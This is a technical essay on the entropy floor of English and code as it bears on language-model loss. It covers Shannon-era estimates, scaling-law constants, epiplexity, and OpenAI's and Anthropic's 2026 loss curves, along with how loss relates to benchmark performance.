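In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King replaced guesses with bets, which show how confident a reader is as well as which character the reader prefers. The reader divides all of an imaginary fortune among the 27 characters, and the stake on the right one pays 27 for 1. If the fortune starts at 1 and has grown to *Sₙ* after *n* characters, the entropy estimate is

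$$\hat H = \log_2 27 - \frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n$$

A reader who always bets half their fortune on the right character multiplies it by 13.5 each time, which gives an estimate of exactly 1 bit per character. The estimate is the reader's loss, calculated using the fraction of the fortune bet on each correct character as its probability. Cover and King's estimate was about 1.3 bits per character, which corresponds to the fortune growing about elevenfold with each character.

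Both experiments measure the unpredictability of English plus people's failures to predict it, and those failures were large. Even small language models predict the next token better than people do. The 14-billion-parameter model in Greene's compression test compressed recent news to 0.60 bits per byte, less than half of Cover and King's figure of 1.3 bits. The texts differ, and only Greene's includes capitals and punctuation, but the comparison suggests that 1.3 bits is well above the floor for ordinary prose.

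### Constants from scaling laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (OpenAI, 2020) proposed laws with no floor, but two of them contradicted each other at large scale, and the paper used the contradiction to guess at a floor. The loss of the best model for a given amount of computation *C* fell as *C* to the power −0.050. The loss that a limited amount of text allows fell as the number of tokens to the power −0.095. The paper estimated that efficient training used most of any extra computation for larger models, so the amount of text grew only as *C* to the power 0.26. The text-limited loss then fell as *C* to a power of about −0.03, more slowly than the loss of the best model, so at some scale the best model would need a lower loss than its training text allowed.

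The two curves cross at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats per token. The researchers conjectured that a model at this point would have extracted all the reliable information in its text, which would make 1.7 a rough estimate of the entropy. They warned that the numbers were highly uncertain.

Their text averaged 4.3 characters per token, so the estimate can be compared with the older ones:

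$$\frac{1.7 \text{ nats per token} \times 1.443 \text{ bits per nat}}{4.3 \text{ characters per token}} \approx 0.57 \text{ bits per character}$$

That is slightly below Shannon's lower bound and close to what Greene measured.

The argument from the crossing point failed in 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues found that efficient training increases text and parameters in equal proportion, so the number of tokens grows as *C* to the power 0.5. The text-limited loss then falls as *C* to the power −0.048, almost parallel to the other curve, and the crossing point moves to a scale nobody will ever reach. Their own constant of 1.69 is probably close to the earlier 1.7 only by coincidence, because they used different text, a different tokenizer and a different argument.

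The constant of 1.69 has problems of its own. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data points from a chart in the Chinchilla paper and repeated the fit. The published formula fitted the recovered points poorly. Its confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann and colleagues had probably made fewer than 500. The new fit was

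$$L = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

For Chinchilla itself, the two formulas give:

| Fit | Constant | Predicted loss | Reducible loss | Reducible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 1.937 | 0.247 | 12.8% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 1.976 | 0.156 | 7.9% |

The two fits predict losses that differ by 2%, but the reducible loss is more than a third smaller under one than under the other. Estimates of how close Chinchilla was to its floor therefore depend heavily on the choice of fit, even though both fits describe the same experiments.

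The two formulas' predictions differ more at larger scale. For a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters and tokens, the original formula predicts a loss of 1.814, below the new formula's floor. A single training run of that size on the same text could show which formula is wrong.

### Estimates made with language models

Researchers can run Cover and King's betting game on millions of passages by using a language model's probabilities as the bets. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) did this in *Large language models and the entropy of English* with four open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the average loss per character on a large collection of web pages and varied how much preceding text they gave the models.

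With 100 characters of context, the models' losses were within Shannon's bounds. The losses kept falling slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, the longest tested, and showed no sign of a plateau, whereas Shannon thought that entropy levels off at around 100 characters. The loss on poetry was much higher and seemed to level off.

If entropy kept falling as the context grew, web text might have no floor above zero. Wolfgang Hilberg had suggested this after reanalyzing Shannon's data, which he thought showed entropy falling in inverse proportion to the square root of the context length. On that curve, lengthening the context from 100 characters to 10,000 would cut the entropy to a tenth. Scheibner and colleagues measured a much slower decline, but they consider it consistent with an entropy that eventually vanishes. In that case, text would have a separate floor for each context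 length and no overall floor that a scaling law could be used to estimate.

The dependence on distant text comes partly from the text itself. Scheibner and colleagues also counted pairs of characters at fixed distances, without using a model, and found weak but real correlations across thousands of characters. As the context grew, the models became almost certain of more tokens, which accounted for about half of the decline in their average uncertainty. During training, one model's predictions from short contexts settled early, while those from long contexts kept improving. Some of the late reduction in loss therefore comes from learning relations between distant parts of a text.

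Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models had almost identical losses. They could all be close to the floor, or they could all be missing the same patterns, since they have similar designs and learned from similar web pages. For three of the models, the average uncertainty in their own predictions also matched their loss. A perfect predictor would show this match, but so would a weather forecaster who announced a 30% chance of rain every day in a town where it rains on 30% of days. Scheibner and colleagues acknowledge that the match has other possible explanations.

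Zhong and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to estimate the entropy of 925 Reddit stories at 2.56 nats per token. They also tried to explain this figure from the stories' structure. A language model divided each story into at most four coherent parts, then divided each part in the same way, often down to single tokens. If every way of dividing a passage is equally likely, the resulting tree has an entropy of about 2.5 nats per token, close to the Llama estimate. The two numbers also roughly agreed for other kinds of text, though the best-fitting maximum number of parts per division ranged from two for AI-written children's stories to six for modern poetry.

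If a story fixes its tree, stories have at least as much entropy as their trees. The 2.5 nats could then provide the missing lower bound, but only if real trees were as random as the theory assumes. Zhong and colleagues tested only whether the sizes of the parts match on average, and these could match even if a good reader could predict most of the divisions. The theory also leaves out word choice, grammar and knowledge of the world. Zhong and colleagues claim only that the tree is a major component of a text's uncertainty.

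### Why there is no single floor

The entropy floor depends on the kind of text, so subtracting the fitted constants 1.69 and 1.82 from Llama's loss of 2.56 nats on Reddit stories doesn't give its distance from the floor, because those constants come from other text. Zhong and colleagues measured higher entropy in adult fiction than in children's stories, and higher still in poetry. Code is usually more predictable than prose because its syntax is strict and names recur. According to a forum post by Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Pachocki expects important new abilities when log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. A loss of 0.7 would be impossible on Chinchilla's text if either fitted constant were right, but it may still be well above the floor for code.

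For mixed text, the floor is the weighted average of its parts' floors. If prose had a floor of 1.8 nats and code one of 0.6, an equal mixture would have a floor of 1.20, and a mixture with 60% code would have a floor of 1.08. A developer who adds code to the test set therefore lowers the loss without improving the model. The floor for web text may also fall as more AI-written text appears on the web. Scharringhausen (2026) found in *Entropy in Large Language Models* that such text has less entropy per word than a large collection of written and spoken American English.

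The floor per token, like the loss, depends on the tokenizer. A floor of 0.6 bits per character is 1.66 nats per token if tokens average four characters, and 1.25 if they average three. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit on loss per token. Mowshowitz mentions a similar concern within one company, that OpenAI's published curve may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Comparing the percentage of loss that is reducible would avoid the problem, because a new tokenizer changes the loss and the floor by the same factor, but calculating that percentage requires knowing the floor.

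Context helps models predict code as well as prose. For example, a program may call a function defined in another file, and a model can hardly guess the function's name without seeing that file. A constant fitted to models with short contexts can therefore be too high for models with long ones.

Repeated text makes it harder to tell how close a model is to the floor. Suppose new text has a floor of 1.80 nats per token, and 5% of the tokens in a test set come from passages the model has memorized. The measured loss could then fall to 1.71. That 0.09-nat drop is more than half of Chinchilla's reducible loss in the newer fit. Scheibner and colleagues included dated BBC articles for this reason, since no model can memorize news from after its training.

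Removing every repeated passage would not give the true floor either, because a perfect predictor of what people publish would have memorized the famous speeches they quote and the standard license notices they paste into their code. Whether to count these passages depends on what the loss is supposed to measure.

### Text that only looks random

Even with the text, tokenizer and context fixed, the lowest loss a predictor can reach depends on how much computation it can use. Computers make random-looking numbers with a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long output. A 256-bit seed can produce a million bits of output, which have at most 256 bits of entropy because there are only 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds. The floor is therefore about 0.0003 bits per bit of output. But a predictor without enough computation to work out the seed does no better than guessing,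 at a loss of 1 bit per bit.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, define a version of entropy that takes this into account. For data *X*, they consider every program *P* that can calculate the probability of a dataset within a time limit *T*. They choose the one that gives the shortest total description, counting both the program's length |*P*| and the bits needed to encode the data with its probabilities:

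$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\Big\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}, \qquad S_T(X) = |P^*|, \qquad H_T(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P^*(X)}\big]$$

*H_T* is the time-bounded entropy, which is how random the data looks to an observer with that time limit. *S_T* is the epiplexity, which is how much structure that observer can learn. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a good pseudorandom generator has nearly as much time-bounded entropy as true randomness, while its epiplexity stays close to a small constant. The result holds for every observer whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length. They assume, as is standard in modern cryptography, that such generators exist.

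Time-bounded entropy can't be lower than ordinary entropy, for the same reason that loss can't. The gap between them is loss that a predictor with more time could remove, but that no predictor within the time limit can distinguish from noise.

Finzi and colleagues use these definitions to resolve three apparent paradoxes. One is that a deterministic calculation cannot create information in classical information theory, yet AlphaZero learned superhuman chess from a short set of rules, and a pseudorandom generator turns 256 random bits into a million that nobody can predict. The result of a long calculation is new information to an observer with limited time, even one who knows the starting point and every rule.

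Another classical result is that a perfect predictor's total loss doesn't depend on the order of the data, so it would be the same on a book read forward or backward. Real language models, however, predict English better from left to right. Finzi and colleagues also trained models on chess games in two formats. In one, the moves came before the final position, which is easy to compute from them. In the other, the position came first, so the model had to infer how the players had reached it. Both formats contain the same information, but the model that saw the position first ended with a higher loss. After further training, it was as good as the other model at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead, apparently because the harder format had made it learn more about the board.

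The remaining paradox is close to the imitation argument, in which a model that learns to match a distribution needs nothing beyond what produced the distribution. To test this, Finzi and colleagues generated data by running a short program forward, but hid some of its input from the model, which had to work out the hidden part from the result. With *h* bits hidden, the loss reached its known floor of *h* bits, but the computation needed grew exponentially with *h*, as if the model had to try all 2ʰ possibilities. That is 1,024 candidates for 10 hidden bits and about a billion for 30.

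Their simplest experiment has a floor of exactly zero. It uses cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and that all change together according to a fixed rule. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to read a random row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. The starting row completely fixes the answer, but the results depended on the rule:

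| Rule | A cell's next value | Loss during training | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbor | Quickly reached its minimum | Low |
| 30 | 1 if either the left neighbor is 1 or at least one of the other two is, but not both | Made no progress | Low |
| 54 | Flips if at least one neighbor is 1 | Fell slowly throughout | High |

Rule 15 only shifts the row and flips every cell, and over 48 steps the flips cancel, leaving just a shift. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the models learned nothing. An ordinary program can calculate the whole Rule 30 answer with 3,072 cell updates (64 × 48), but a researcher who saw only the models' loss curve would conclude that the data was pure noise, with a floor of 1 bit per cell.

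A change of method can reveal such hidden order. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared a model that predicted the final row directly with one that worked through the intermediate rows, much as a chain of thought does. The step-by-step model did worse with little computation, but past a certain amount it suddenly did better, probably because it had learned to apply the rule itself. At that point, the shortest total description of the data also dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues consider this uncommon because natural data rarely has such a simple rule behind it.

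### Whether a fitted constant could fall

Longer contexts, more computation per token or a new network design could lower the fitted constant for the same test set by removing loss that earlier models could not. Extrapolating the curve can overestimate or underestimate the floor, so the true floor could also be higher than a published constant.

Finzi and colleagues expect time-bounded entropy to fall as computation grows, under the usual assumptions about how neural networks scale. Their theory doesn't determine how large the drop would be for human text. They estimate the time-bounded entropy of a trillion tokens of language from published scaling laws, but those laws already contain a fitted constant, so the estimate can't be used to check whether that constant is too high.

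The drop in loss may well be small. No amount of computation can determine whether an author will write "big" or "large", so the hidden patterns would have to be in tokens that a predictor could work out with enough computation, such as the output of a program. These tokens may be a tiny share of text, though the last-bits argument implies that they could still matter a great deal for ability.

Cotra and Denain calculate that the losses of OpenAI's models have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before, which gives indirect evidence about the floor for code. If the measurements are sound, the slow progress up to 2025 did not mean that the models had almost reached the floor.

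*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself names the unknown floor as one of four difficulties with using perplexity as a shared measure. Larsen and colleagues are not very worried about it. They see it as a problem for deciding when to limit training, and think developers should slow down now wherever the floor is.

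That answer works for a policy of slowing down, but it doesn't help anyone judge how much progress is left. The loss alone doesn't show how much of it is reducible. For a model with a loss of 0.70 nats per token on a company's code, only 7% of the loss is reducible if the floor is 0.65, but half is reducible if the floor is 0.35.

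## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss records show

Laboratories rarely publish the losses of their best models, so outsiders have mostly had to reason from small models and old scaling laws. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a loss record in late 2026. OpenAI's is especially useful for studying the entropy floor because its models' loss hardly moved for almost three years and then fell quickly.

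### OpenAI's figures

The chart that Pachocki published on November 22 runs from GPT-3.5, released in 2022, to GPT-6.2 Astra and one internal model. Each base model predicted the same held-out code. overfeed.news lists the main values from his article, all approximate:

| Model or threshold | Loss in nats | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
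| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

The last column is *e* raised to minus the loss, the probability that would produce that loss if every correct token received it.

The loss fell by 0.15 nats per token from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, which makes a typical token about 16% more probable. Over a passage of 100 tokens, perhaps ten lines of code, the difference adds up to 15 nats, so the later model gives a typical passage *e*¹⁵, or about 3 million, times the probability that GPT-4 gave it. Both probabilities are still tiny, about 3 in 10⁴⁰ for GPT-4 and 1 in 10³³ for the later model, because a programmer could have written the passage in so many other ways. The factor of 3 million doesn't measure ability, since better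 guesses about line breaks also contribute to it.

Pachocki mostly matched abilities to particular losses after the fact. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. Pachocki's window from 0.68 to 0.70 contains ln 2, or one bit per token, but that has no special meaning because the same models would have a different loss with another tokenizer. The window is best read as an extrapolation from what happened at 0.76.

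He also proposes that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and pass each limit only after they reach a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning.

### The flat years

Raschka and Mowshowitz drew nearly opposite conclusions about pretraining from the same chart. Raschka thought it confirmed his 2025 view that pretraining was not plateauing but had become boring while reinforcement learning got the attention. Mowshowitz saw little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He thought pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

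The main exception in those years was GPT-4.5, a large and expensive model that OpenAI released in early 2025. Mowshowitz notes that its loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, released in 2026. OpenAI could therefore already reach a lower loss in early 2025, though its next models had higher losses. If a floor had kept the other models from a lower loss, it would have limited GPT-4.5 too. Mowshowitz is right about most of the models OpenAI released in that period, but the method could still lower loss, as Raschka argues.

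OpenAI's models kept becoming more capable up to GPT-5.2, though someone who saw only their losses could easily have concluded that they had reached the ceiling. Lorica points out, for example, that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149.

### The break in February 2026

For METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight line segments to OpenAI's data, which cover 13 models, and left the internal model out of the fit. The fit was best with the bend in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year before the bend and about 0.156 nats a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast.

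The ratio is much less certain than its decimal place suggests, because its denominator is very small. The ratio would be about 10 if the earlier rate were 0.016 instead of 0.022, and 4 if it were 0.039. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend.

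A straight line also fits the earlier period badly. The first segment falls by roughly 0.08 nats between 2022 and the break, but loss had already dropped by 0.08 nats from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. The record therefore looks more like an early drop, a long plateau and a second drop over only about nine months than two steady rates of decline.

If the newer rate continued, a company with a model at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months and 0.68 in about six. At the earlier rate, the same steps would take between two and a half and four years. Any forecast of Pachocki's window therefore depends heavily on what caused the break.

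### What the acceleration implies about the floor

A scaling law with a floor predicts that loss falls more and more slowly if a developer's inputs grow steadily. Let effective computation mean the computation used for training, multiplied by whatever better algorithms save. If it grows by the same factor every year, the reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage every year. Writing *E* for the floor, *R*₀ for the reducible loss at the start and *t* for the time in years,

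$$L(t) = E + R_0\,e^{-kt}, \qquad -\frac{dL}{dt} = k\,\big(L(t)-E\big)$$

The constant *k* is larger when effective computation grows faster or when loss responds to it more strongly. The second equation gives the rate at which loss falls as *k* times the remaining reducible loss, so the fall slows in proportion as that loss shrinks.

Getting closer to the floor cannot make loss fall faster. If loss began falling seven times as fast while the reducible loss was shrinking, then *k* must have grown more than sevenfold, wherever the floor lies. The other possibilities are that the floor moved, perhaps because the models could use more context, or that the measurements are misleading.

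Some rough numbers help to show which period was unusual. Take the estimate from Epoch AI that Ord quoted, that effective computation grew 12 times a year, and the figure of 90 times for halving the reducible loss. Together they imply that the reducible loss shrinks by about 32% a year. From a loss of 0.90, close to where OpenAI's models stayed for years, the expected fall depends on the floor:

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss at 0.90 | Expected fall in the next year |
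|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

METR's figure for 2026, 0.156, falls between the values in the table's top two rows, but its figure for the earlier years, 0.022, is below every value in the table. By this comparison, the slow earlier years need more explanation than the fast months of 2026. The table can't be used to identify the true floor, because the factor of 90 comes from a fit to other text and OpenAI's inputs may have grown at a very different pace.

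The plateau could have misled people. Suppose someone in 2025 had assumed that inputs were growing at the usual pace and that loss was falling slowly because it was near its floor. They would have calculated a reducible loss of only 0.022/0.32, or about 0.07 nats, which puts the floor at 0.83. OpenAI's later models reached losses well below that.

If the test code was new to the models, its floor must be lower than 0.76. How much lower is unknown, but Pachocki expects models to enter the window from 0.68 to 0.70, which only makes sense if he thinks the floor is lower than that.

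### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 and put OpenAI's beside it. Loss falls over time in both, but the levels can't be compared because the companies measured loss on different data.

The shapes of the two companies' loss curves are easier to compare. According to Techkoll, METR updated its analysis after Kaplan's post to say that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. METR attributes part of this difference to earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat while Anthropic's kept falling.

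This is some of the best evidence that OpenAI's plateau was not the entropy floor of human text. Laboratories train on broadly similar data, so if they had all been nearing that floor, Anthropic's loss curve should have flattened too. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each test set has its own floor and Anthropic's could have been further away. But together with GPT-4.5, it suggests that the plateau came from OpenAI's choices or difficulties in those years.

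### A backlog arriving at once

The simplest account of what happened comes from *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong. According to the comment, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems, and the improvements it had been accumulating all reached its models at once. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR for leaving it out of its analysis.

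OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. That date is close to METR's bend. From the labels on OpenAI's chart, gw infers that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, which leaves time for a few successive and possibly overlapping increases in scale. OpenAI could have made these increases quickly if it already had more computing capacity than its earlier pretraining runs used.

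A backlog of that size would be large enough to account for a fall to 0.76 without any new source of progress. Two years of growth at 12 times a year comes to 144 times the effective computation. By the same rough figures as before, applying it all at once would cut the reducible loss by a little more than half. The loss would fall from 0.90 to about 0.69 if the floor is 0.50, and to about 0.77 if the floor is 0.65.

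Much of the backlog may have been better algorithms rather than more chips. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, who works at METR and was speaking personally, as saying that efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. OpenAI's chart plots loss against the date, so readers can't use it to separate the two. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation. Better algorithms would then show up as lower loss at equal computation, while more computation alone would only move a model further along the same curve.

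### Code, tokenizers and a small test set

Other explanations concern the measurement. Ord has objected that OpenAI measures loss on code and has been emphasizing code more in training its recent models. Training on more code lowers the loss on code, even if the model predicts other text no better. In the newer Chinchilla fit, the penalty for limited data is inversely proportional to the number of tokens raised to the power 0.366. If that also held for code alone, quadrupling the code in the training set would cut a data penalty of 0.10 nats to 0.06, which would account for about a quarter of a 0.15-nat drop.

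Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found little sign of this problem in other companies' models. He measured the losses of 19 open base models, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, on web text, code and miscellaneous material that appeared after the models' training data ended. Losses on the three mixes were strongly correlated, and his estimates of progress were about the same whichever mix he used.

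This makes a purely code-driven break less likely but doesn't rule one out, because two losses can be strongly correlated across models even if one falls twice as fast as the other. Ivanov is also unsure whether his results apply to the leading closed models. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the same models' losses on recent prose.

OpenAI's change of tokenizer would have raised the loss per token, which is the opposite of what a skeptic needs. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and GPT-4o, in May 2024, moved to one of about 200,000. If the larger vocabulary cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 nats per token instead of 0.91. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, its chart would understate progress during the flat years by about 0.05 nats. Correcting it would make those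 years less flat and the later acceleration smaller. But the switch came 21 months before METR's bend and can't have caused the second drop.

Ord also worries that the whole curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. Random error from a small test set seems too small to explain the drop. If two models' losses typically differ by half a nat on any one token, a test of 10,000 tokens would measure their average difference to within about 0.005 nats. Code is repetitive, so the real error would be larger, but it would have to be 30 times larger to match the drop of 0.15 nats.

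A systematic error is more plausible. Suppose most of the test code dates from 2025 and calls software libraries that hardly existed before. GPT-4 would then predict it badly because it lacks recent knowledge, and each model trained on later data would have an advantage that has little to do with general ability. If the relevant documentation entered the training data all at once, the loss could fall sharply for the same reason. A second test set drawn from code of a different age would guard against this error, which could occur even if the test passages were kept out of training.

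### Help from AI

The most consequential possibility is that AI systems are now speeding up the research that lowers loss. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and Lorica adds that he expects AI itself to contribute. That is a forecast, and the timing counts against AI assistance as an explanation for the break. If a large training run takes three or four months, the models released around the break depended on decisions from 2025, when AI tools were considerably weaker. AI assistance could more easily have contributed to the models from later in 2026.

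In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Because each company sped up only once and by a similar factor, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may simply be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later than it did at OpenAI. Many people instead credit Anthropic's speed-up to AI help with research.

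That explanation can't be extended to OpenAI's loss, because reinforcement learning barely changes the base model's loss. But a company that adopts a method late can accelerate abruptly while only catching up, so a bend in one company's curve doesn't necessarily mean that the whole field has changed speed.

If OpenAI's research had suddenly become several times more productive, its models' abilities should have accelerated as well, but Techkoll reports that neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's shows a break matching the one in loss. In a December 5 research note, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest a possible explanation. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as a longer chain of thought, and improvement in that skill can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. If OpenAI's progress came mainly from better use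 of tokens before 2026 and more from pretraining afterward, the scores could rise steadily through both periods. METR reviews research notes less closely than its reports.

If OpenAI was mostly catching up on a backlog of old improvements, the fall in loss should slow in 2027 once those improvements are in use, even if the floor is still far off. If AI is speeding up research, loss could keep falling at the same rate or faster until too little reducible loss remains for the faster research to sustain that pace. A slowdown in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that the floor is near, because the end of a backlog would look much the same.

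## How well loss predicts performance on tasks

OpenAI's losses fell abruptly in 2026 while its models' capability scores kept to their earlier pace, so loss and ability don't always move together, though among base models they are usually closely linked. The strength and shape of this link determine how much a model near its entropy floor could still improve on tasks.

### Base models near a straight line

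Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 publicly available base models from many organizations. They measured each model's loss in bits per character on roughly 100 million characters each of web pages, code and mathematics papers. They used the newest text they could collect to avoid anything the models had trained on. They also tested the models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

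The correlation between average loss and average score was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. Scores typically differed from the fitted line by 3.1 percentage points. Together, these figures imply a standard deviation in scores of about 8.4 points, so the models varied widely. If the losses had covered only a quarter of the range, with the same scatter around the line, the correlation would have been about −0.53. Loss therefore becomes a worse guide to which leading model is better as they approach the same floor, even if the underlying line stays the same.

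Loss also predicts performance better when it is measured on text that resembles the task. Huang and colleagues found a much weaker correlation when they compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. OpenAI's published losses were all measured on code, so they are probably a better guide to programming than to knowledge of history.

Three Qwen models scored well above the line in mathematics, and a check for memorized text suggested that they had been trained on some of the benchmark problems. Huang and colleagues left them out of the mathematics fit. DeepSeek's coding models also scored well above the line, perhaps because their training data included material similar to the tests.

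### From a loss to an error rate

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. Among models trained on the same collection, the average error on 17 tasks followed the formula

$$\mathrm{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

*L* is the loss, and ε, *k* and γ are constants that the researchers fitted to the results. The error approaches ε when the loss is very high. The made-up values ε = 0.85, *k* = 2.1 and γ = 0.8 give this pattern:

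| Loss in nats | Error | Drop from row above |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 66% | |
| 2.5 | 57% | 9 points |
| 2.0 | 43% | 14 points |
| 1.5 | 22% | 21 points |

Each further half-nat reduction in loss raises the score about one and a half times as much as the one before, which gives some support to the view that the last fractions of loss carry extra ability. But under this formula, the entropy floor also puts a ceiling on the score. If the floor were 1.5 nats, the best possible base model would still get 22% of the questions wrong. Close to the floor, each halving of the reducible loss would achieve only about half of the remaining improvement.

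The formula can't hold at every loss, because with these values it gives zero error at 1.13 nats and negative error below that. It also describes base models of modest size on fairly easy tasks, so it isn't a reliable way to calculate the best score any model could reach.

Average error across tasks was much easier to predict than error on a single task. Gadre and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict the results of 6.9-billion-parameter models. For the model trained on the C4 dataset, the prediction of average error was off by 0.14% of its value. The prediction for HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a story, was off by 80%. The accuracy of the average prediction also depended on including a fairly large model in the fit. For another dataset, RedPajama, leaving out the one 1.4-billion-parameter model raised the prediction error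 from 0.05% to 10.6%.

### Abilities that appear below a threshold

Some task scores stay at chance across a wide range of model sizes before they rise. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for emergent abilities by comparing models by loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks at intervals during training. Models with equal loss had about the same scores, whatever their size. Another 28 models, trained from scratch on different amounts of text, mostly showed the same relationship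 between loss and score.

On eight tasks, including reading comprehension and general-knowledge questions, scores improved steadily from the start as loss fell, with correlations between −0.96 and −0.99. The other four tasks were the examination questions in MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, and a set of grade-school mathematics problems in English and Chinese versions. Scores on all four stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then began to climb. Someone who tested only models with a loss above 2.2 would have seen no progress on these four tasks, even though the loss was falling.

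The 2.2 figure applies only to this text and tokenizer, and it can't be used to tell whether other thresholds lie between today's losses and the floor. Pachocki's forecast of transformative abilities at a slightly lower loss assumes such a threshold, but Du and colleagues found theirs by training models past it, and their method can't find one in advance.

### Sudden scores from gradual improvement

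A score can also jump because of the way the test counts answers. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in 2023, using a task in which a model earns credit only if every token of its answer is right. In the formula that Gadre and colleagues quote from them, an answer of ℓ tokens has an error rate of about

$$\mathrm{Err} \approx 1 - \mathrm{PP}^{-\ell} = 1 - e^{-\ell L},$$

where PP is the perplexity. For an answer of ten tokens:

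| Loss per answer token | Probability of each token | All ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 90% |

On a test of 100 questions, a model in the top row would almost certainly score zero, and one in the next row would score zero about half the time. The ability would seem to appear suddenly somewhere below a loss of 0.5, although the probability of each token had been rising throughout. A score that gave credit for each correct token would show the earlier progress. The table gives the loss on the answers, which, as Du and colleagues point out, differs from the average loss over all the pretraining text.

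All-or-nothing scoring could explain a late rise on mathematics problems, where one slip spoils a solution, but it can't easily explain the threshold on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter. Du and colleagues also measured the probability their models gave the right option, which can rise gradually even when accuracy doesn't. It stayed at chance until about the same loss as accuracy did. The multiple-choice format doesn't seem to be the cause either, because scores on a reading test with a similar format improved from the start.

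The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, did improve before the threshold. But a model can improve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. Lower scores are better. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on one at random scores 1.5 on average, and a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, although neither picks the right answer more often than chance.

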